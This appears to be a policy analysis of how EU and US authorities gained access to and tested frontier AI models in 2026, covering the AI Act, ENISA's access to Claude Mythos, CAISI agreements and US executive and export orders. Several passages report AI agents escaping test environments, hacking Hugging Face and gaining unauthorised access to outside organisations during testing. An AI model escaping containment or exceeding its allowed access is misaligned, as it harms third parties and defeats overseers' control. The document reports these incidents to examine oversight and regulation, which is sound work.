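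A developer might also keep its best model for its own staff. The Act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's guidelines accordingly treat internal use as placing on the market if a service to customers depends on it. This could cover a model that writes the code of a developer's commercial products, but is less likely to cover one that only helps researchers design its successor. The preamble can guide a court's reading of the Act's articles, but it cannot create a duty that they do not contain.

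Two incidents made internal testing an urgent issue. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Lawyers argue in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) that the AI Act's research exemption puts internal testing outside the AI Office's powers.

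According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission would not apply the Act while a model was in testing, but the Act would apply once the model got out and affected the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports.

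A weakness in the official's argument is that a model can affect a market without anyone placing it on that market. An agent that breaks into a server is not a product supplied to a customer. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* discusses. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape from a sealed environment hardly fits that definition.

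The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would make little sense there if everything before launch were exempt. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the model involved was already on sale in Europe, or was later launched there, the company would have had to assess the risks of its development at some point. For a model that never reaches Europe, the lawyers' reading fits the text better.

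Article 92 gives the AI Office a strong right of access to models that European customers can use, but its right of access to other models is doubtful. No court has ruled on any of this. On either reading, the AI Office does not get the pre-launch access that UK AISI has.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission began with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the summer's incidents. In late July, before its powers took effect, officials said they were in talks with both, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

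The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman told her that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

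Only about ten of those companies, the ones with the most advanced models, received questions on safety and security, while about 20 others were asked about copyright and training data. Virkkunen gave this breakdown in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), some developers did not get a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them.

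The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission also asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, Constantin reports. It sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work, and Virkkunen stressed that evaluators need expertise and enough time. Outside evaluation was probably the most consequential part of the exercise for a developer that had given its outside testers a few days before launch.

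The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that answering was optional. Companies may decline a "simple" request for some AI systems, according to Mondaq, but Article 91 gives them no such option for general-purpose models.

In October the Commission turned to the incidents. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg later reported that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. The answer could determine whether the Commission's theory of the escaped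 model applies.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and under the Act the AI Office is expected to request documents before it requests access to a model. Staffing may be another constraint. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question about it in the spring. Under the plan Virkkunen presented in July (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*), the EU's own evaluation capacity is not due to start work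 until 2027. If the AI Office orders a full cyber evaluation before then, it will probably need outside experts and the developer's own computers to run it.

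## Europe's request for access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost four months before the Commission would gain the power to demand access to a model, so European officials had to request access. Five months after the announcement, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a newer version, Mythos 5. The US government caused part of the delay, although much of the press reporting on its role relies on unnamed sources.

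### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, all American, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This access was for defensive work, not for testing the model's capabilities. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they could scan their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

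Anthropic limited the release because Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other developers had similar models. It also wanted better filters before it sold a model of this class to everyone.

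American agencies also had to negotiate access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms for federal agencies, despite Anthropic's bitter dispute with the Pentagon. By the end of April, the NSA had the model, and UK AISI had already tested it.

Anthropic then wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relays Bloomberg's account, which relies on an anonymous official. The White House was concerned about security and, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, computing power. Officials including David Sacks, the president's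 AI adviser, believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Presumably they feared that new users would compete with the government for it.

Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about bringing in more participants, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It thus disputed one of the reasons for the objection but not the objection itself. The press described a disagreement rather than a legal ban, but Anthropic had good reason not to ignore the White House. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that the company had only recently begun to mend its relations with the administration.

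### Seven weeks without access

European finance ministers wanted banks and companies to have access to Mythos so that they could check their own systems. The Commission wanted access to understand the model's risks, which is closer to asking to test it.

Euro area finance ministers discussed the matter on 4 May. Their president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said afterwards that Europe did not have "the luxury" of doing without channels to the United States. Two days later, the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on Mythos. Anthropic declined to attend because of the short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained the model. She also said that "our analysis of the model" showed significant capabilities. Without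 access, that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had written.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said on 28 May that Anthropic had provided "extensive information" about the risks. Such information can help officials prepare, but they could not verify it without access to the model.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to obtain access to Mythos for ENISA. Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed". It may lack the power to do so, because it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer has shared only with selected partners.

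### OpenAI's offer

In the second week of May, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission to offer access to the company's own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. He said OpenAI had also begun to contact member states. LaCasse, who relays Politico's report of 11 May, describes the offer as part of an effort by Anthropic's competitors to present themselves as alternatives.

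Osborne said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". OpenAI was therefore offering access for defensive use. He did not mention a version of the model without filters, enough computing power for repeated runs, or the right to publish findings, all of which would matter to an independent evaluator.

It is also unclear whether anyone in Brussels received GPT-5.5-Cyber and, if so, who. According to LaCasse's headline, OpenAI granted access, but the article describes talks about an offer. A Commission spokesperson told Newman (2026) that the EU agency ENISA had received a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by September (*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

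### The offer to ENISA

In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to meet Anthropic. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story of 28 May, dates the meeting to that day, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates it to 29 May.

The claim that the EU would need American permission also comes from Bloomberg's story, in which one unnamed person said that any final decision on access would "likely require approval from the U.S. government". The story does not cite a law or a formal procedure, but this expectation fitted the White House's behaviour in April, and events in June would make it look well founded.

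Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), published on 1 June. On the record, Regnier welcomed only "potential future access", and ENISA said it did not yet have the model.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main criterion as whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, but the announcement does not list those requirements. ENISA fits the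 criterion poorly because it advises governments and does not maintain software that millions of people use. The Commission's lobbying probably did more to get it into the programme.

Anthropic would not name the new partners. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries that the Financial Times got from an unnamed person. Seven are EU members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. If the list is right, Anthropic had selected organisations in those seven countries while the EU's agency was still discussing terms.

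The June expansion was much larger than the one the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The administration had apparently dropped its objection or obtained changes that satisfied it. Either way, Anthropic seems to have expanded the programme only after talking to the administration.

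ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on security. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks who said the EU side needed a framework to guarantee "secure access". heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the talks said another unresolved point was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Glasswing partners use Mythos through Anthropic's own service or an American cloud provider, so any code they want to check has to leave their network. An EU institution could therefore end up sending an American company material that could be used to list the institution's unrepaired weaknesses.

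Before the two sides had settled this, a US export order in June barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would "intensify" its discussions with Anthropic.

### What ENISA received

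The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026), another Bloomberg story, attributes the delay since May to "months of wrangling over the type and scope" of access, which the American restrictions then complicated.

ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. However, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

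| Model | Release | What ENISA had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, selected partners | An offer in late May, but no access by 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June, approved partners | Access, confirmed on 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Restricted | No access on 10 September |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | – | Access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Access by 10 September |

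OpenAI handed over Astra quickly, but it had already begun to release the model, so this was not early access. ENISA got Mythos 5 late, though the public could not use that model.

ENISA's permitted uses of Mythos 5 are only partly known. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA's access is "explicitly limited to defensive use", the same condition that Glasswing's other participants accept. The Commission, however, says that ENISA is "testing" the model. These descriptions are compatible if ENISA uses Mythos to look for flaws in EU software and reports how well it performs. They are harder to reconcile if testing means having the model attack a simulated network to see how far an attacker could get. A contract could reasonably count this as defensive use, but neither side has published the terms.

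The Next Web reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed which configuration ENISA received, so it is unclear whether the agency could test the model without its filters.

ENISA evaluates offensive capability in at least one other case. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports a spokesperson's confirmation that in October the agency was testing how well models from the French company Mistral find, repair and exploit flaws. It would be odd for the agency to test a French model for these abilities and not Mythos, but the Mistral tests do not prove that Anthropic's terms allow it to test Mythos this way.

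The Commission's statement names only ENISA. There is no public sign that the AI Office, which would need evidence about the model to supervise it, has used Mythos. ENISA got the model through negotiation rather than an access decision under Article 92, so The Next Web overstates the law's role when it presents this access as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. The start of the AI Office's powers on 2 August may have strengthened the Commission's negotiating position, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

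On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its access for security professionals into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and said that existing Glasswing members would move to one of them. Techzine counts ENISA among those members, so in principle the newest version should now be available to the agency. ECO's article of 15 October mentions only the access granted in September.

### Who decided

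Anthropic chose whom to invite and set the security conditions. The EU could accept the terms or hold out for better ones, and that bargaining caused some of the summer delay. The US government could also slow or stop the release, which it did in April by objecting and in June through a legal order.

Techzine reported that even after the government lifted the June restrictions, Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations. ENISA's access in September must have followed a change in that policy or an exception to it. The Commission credited its "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention American approval. We do not know whether a US official approved ENISA's access specifically, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic would have gone against the government's wishes so soon after the export order.

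The EU did try to talk to Washington directly. In late May a Commission spokesperson said the EU wanted to step up discussions with the United States on advanced AI models, and on 1 June Regnier said the Commission was "intensifying" its talks with like-minded partners, "including the United States". The request was vague, covering advanced models in general, and one of Bloomberg's sources said no date had been set for a meeting with the administration. In July the Commission again promised to "intensify" discussions, this time with Anthropic.

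The EU and the US do not appear to have reached an agreement on access to Mythos. On 1 December, European digital ministers were still calling for an international agreement on AI safety, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to speak "with one voice" in promoting such an agreement. His French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe must help build a framework even if some parts of the world think AI safety is none of its business.

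### Narrow or wide release

In April, Anthropic had a strong case for a narrow release. Defenders need to know whether a flaw is exploitable, so a filter that blocks every request for an exploit would also block much legitimate security work. In June the company admitted that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

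Repair also takes time. In the first weeks the partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. If many more people had searched the same open-source projects, volunteer maintainers would have received more reports than they could handle, and some of the finders would have been criminals. But this argument is weaker for a bank that scans its own private code, because the bank can repair what it finds without adding to anyone else's queue.

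Leaks were another concern. Every new partner has employees who might misuse the model and accounts that somebody might steal. Because the weights stay with Anthropic and its cloud providers, a careless partner is more likely to leak a list of flaws than the model itself. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic itself exposed a draft of its announcement through a misconfigured publishing system.

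Europe benefited from Glasswing even without access to Mythos. A repair to Linux protects servers in Lisbon as well as in Chicago, whoever found the flaw. But Glasswing's partners do not check a Portuguese utility's own code or network setup. To have those checked with Mythos, the utility needs its own access or a security company that has it, and Portugal is not among the countries on the Financial Times' list. Henna Virkkunen made the general point in December that Europe's cybersecurity was only as strong as its "weakest link".

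The benefit of keeping Mythos scarce was also temporary. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Only defenders with access could use that head start, and ENISA got Mythos 5 more than three months after the prediction. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a warning about its cyber capabilities. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need such tools.

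Some European officials thought the argument about Mythos distracted from more basic work. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already repairing flaws with less capable models and that Mythos was not "doomsday" for security. Despina Spanou of the Commission wanted governments to finish implementing existing cybersecurity law. Six of the 27 member states had not yet passed national rules under NIS2, the EU's main law on the security of essential services, according to figures LaCasse cites. An organisation that leaves known flaws unrepaired for months needs to repair them more urgently than it needs a model that finds new ones.

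All this supports keeping Mythos off general sale, but it does not explain well why ENISA had to wait until September. Once about 200 organisations were due to have the model, one more vetted public body would have added little risk of misuse. Protecting EU data was a serious reason for delay, as was the export order while it lasted. ENISA's access, however, did little for the banks and utilities that the finance ministers had in mind.

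Europe's dependence on the United States is the hardest problem to solve with more access. At a second hearing on 14 July, which Anthropic did attend, the Dutch MEP Dirk Gotink said that the American restrictions had shown the transatlantic partnership to be less solid than Europeans had expected. His colleague Kim van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to keep the model from being "weaponized for geopolitical gain", White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, answered that the company was working with the US government on a framework to give foreign customers more predictability. But if European banks and agencies build their defences around Mythos, another order from Washington would do more damage than the one in June. Some buyers have begun to hedge. According to heise online, BNP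 Paribas has expanded its partnership with Mistral to prepare for the new generation of cyber models.

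## American testing agreements and the executive order of June 2026

Developers give American authorities unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Until mid-2026 the main government partner in these agreements was CAISI, a civilian standards body that cannot compel developers to take part. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second route, in which the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify and keeps its threshold secret.

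### CAISI's agreements with developers

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

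The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, as well as other research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. NIST does not say which developers withhold such versions.

The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. This helps cyber evaluations because a tester who knows how foreign intelligence services attack government networks can build a more realistic cyber range than one who relies on public information. Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

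By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total is hard to interpret because NIST does not separate tests before release from tests after it, or cyber tests from others, and two versions of one model may count as two evaluations. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian article that draws on Euronews, notes that the authorities had not named the models or described the changes negotiated in the new agreements. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 before release.

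CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Section 3 of the order

The order of 2 June could have been stricter. An earlier draft had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). President Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

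Section 3 of the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a way of measuring models and a framework for getting access to them. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, were responsible for this work and had to consult NIST and several White House officials. The order does not mention CAISI, although four weeks earlier NIST had described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

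A "classified benchmarking process" measures models' advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that passes the threshold is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST has a say in the system's design but no stated part in deciding which models it covers.

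The order's definition considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

The access part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

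The order counts the 30 days back from the day on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although press accounts usually count them back from public release. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to receive the model. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might get it in November or much later, because the order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and general release.

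Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The full period would be enough for serious testing and is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

The order leaves open what the government may do with the model in that time. It requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure, but it never states that the access is for testing. Officials could measure how well the model attacks a simulated network, or use the model to look for flaws in the government's own systems. The other partners' access is more clearly for defense, since its purpose is to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

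Under its final provision, Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and officials could still use other powers, as they did the same month when they restricted Anthropic's newest models under export law. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that fears a leak of its model needs a separate contract with the government.

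### Could an ally be a trusted partner?

The order gives foreign governments no role in the tests and does not name them among the trusted partners, but it does not exclude them either. It never defines "trusted partner", and the clause about critical infrastructure does not say that the infrastructure must be American.

The rest of the order suggests the opposite. It describes an "America First cybersecurity effort" that enhances "our global AI dominance". It lists the bodies that should get help with access to covered models as federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

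In early July, Stan relayed a Financial Times report that the standards under negotiation would clarify who gets access inside the United States and abroad. A month later the framework was complete, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

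The order's text would allow ENISA or UK AISI to become a trusted partner if the developer and the US government both agreed, but it does not say who prevails if they disagree. The AI Office would fit this role less easily, because partners receive a model to strengthen defences, while a regulator needs it to judge the developer's compliance. A foreign body that qualified would still get access only after American officials. However, section 3 does not forbid a developer from giving an ally a model outside the framework.

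### The August framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its 1 August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to it, although one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies attended.

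The White House went further than the order by deciding not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the absence of classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

What outsiders know of the content therefore comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed, mainly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

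| Subject | Order of 2 June | August framework, according to unnamed sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Open models | No specific mention | Excluded |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
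| Protection of the model | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed logs, limits on employees' access |
| Officials in charge | NSA director designates models | Officials from several agencies review them |
| Trusted partners | Government and developer choose together | Unclear |

If these accounts are right, the framework may cover more than the order's definition does, because "national security risks" could include biological weapons. The NSA's secret threshold may also give both vague terms a precise meaning that officials would not share at the meeting.

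The exclusion of open models leaves out the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. This hardly limits the government's testing after release, because CAISI can download such models, as it did with GLM-5.2. The exclusion matters more when an American company is about to publish the weights of a strong model, because a test before release is the last chance to act on a dangerous result. Yet Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

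The order is ambiguous about which employees its access limits cover. Nolan takes them to mean that a developer's staff could not freely use the model during the review. That would be significant, because companies use new models internally for some time before selling them, and most AI rules do not cover this internal use. But the order makes its insider-risk requirements conditions for the government's access, so the employees may be civil servants.

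Officials also asked companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix what the testers find. Such tests also come too late to prevent accidents inside the company before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, ran partly on an unreleased model.

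In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review under the framework and called the process "productive", CBS News reports. Companies and officials do not have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Outsiders cannot tell from Altman's remark how long the government had Astra, whether it tested the model without filters, or whether the NSA designated it.

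### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Under the Accord, the companies should assess risks, monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour internally, and bring in outside reviewers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Cyberattacks are among the main risks the Accord addresses, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The Accord appears to have no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

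The reported terms give private reviewers a larger part in testing but give the government no new access to models. This makes the Accord a weak check, because a company can limit what an outside evaluator sees or stop using one whose findings it dislikes. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked in the Associated Press article what role would be left for government testing if the largest companies set up their own testing. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

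Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its recommendations are therefore due around February 2027.

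The Force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested a stronger role for the government, saying in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". In one arrangement he discussed, independent auditors would report to company boards, and officials could verify compliance and take enforcement action. This would be a change from the June order, which relies on developers to come forward. It is unclear how far the Force could take it without new legislation, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The Force has moved faster on incident reports, which Clayton may make mandatory.

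On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It advises testers to check that their monitoring works, keep evidence when an agent does something it was not told to do, and verify containment before letting the agent resume. In July, models that UK AISI was testing took action against real people, so the advice is relevant to governments as well as companies. Anyone may share the document, so European testers can use it, unlike the August framework.

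CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had become less visible. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which gives firmer support to a similar claim by Head Topics. Its director had lasted only days in April, his replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre still helped write the October practices, and later in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the centre's draft about measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it.

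The loss seems to be in reports on how particular systems perform. Members of Congress began asking about these reports in August. Foreign governments could learn from them without an agreement with Washington. The July assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI, for instance, included scores for American models on the same cyber range.

### Speed, candour and secrecy

The administration defends a voluntary system largely on grounds of speed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, rejects "top-down" regulation and promises that the "best and safest tech" will reach users rapidly. The record partly supports this argument. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations before the AI Office could demand access to any model, and officials completed the framework 60 days after the order. By early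 December, the AI Office had still not announced an evaluation. However, the first American agreements, made under the Biden administration, were also voluntary, so the speed is an advantage of voluntary testing in general and has little to do with the new order.

Another argument is that a developer may tell officials more when they cannot fine it for what they learn. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says he wants talks with companies to be "candid and comprehensive" without holding back development. CAISI receives unfiltered models that no law required developers to hand over, which suggests that this approach can work. But a company might submit its flagship model and not disclose an internal one that worries its own staff, and under the present rules nobody outside the company would notice.

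Secrecy is easiest to defend for the tests themselves. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train their models on them and attackers would learn which skills the agency considers most dangerous. Companies might also stop just short of a threshold if it were public. These reasons do not apply to the framework's general rules, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how officials choose trusted partners or whether a foreign government can apply.

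American critics disagree about what the danger is. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, thinks a rulebook that only tech companies can read will not protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, fears a "de facto licensing regime" that is more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration attempted. Nolan, who quotes both, also reports that smaller developers worry customers will prefer models that look "government-approved".

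Both criticisms have some force. Developers can legally stay out, so the system may miss the companies with something to hide. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. Anthropic learned in April that a White House objection could matter a great deal even without a legal ban.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) focuses on the NSA, whose director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch an error. The article proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they work with the agencies whose standards they would assess, so they would not be fully independent.

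Published criteria would help allies a little, because ENISA could find out whether it was eligible, but allies would still not have access to the test results. The order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention foreign authorities. If the US government says nothing about a new model, a European official cannot tell whether the NSA found it harmless, found a problem that the developer then fixed, or never received it.

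A developer may know the results of the government's tests, but national security law may require it to redact them from the report it submits under the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office could therefore receive the results of the company's own tests but not the government's, even if the government's tests were better.

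## The American export order of June 2026

Section 3 of the executive order of 2 June 2026 did not authorise mandatory licences for frontier models, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

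### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong filters and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern. News Times (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

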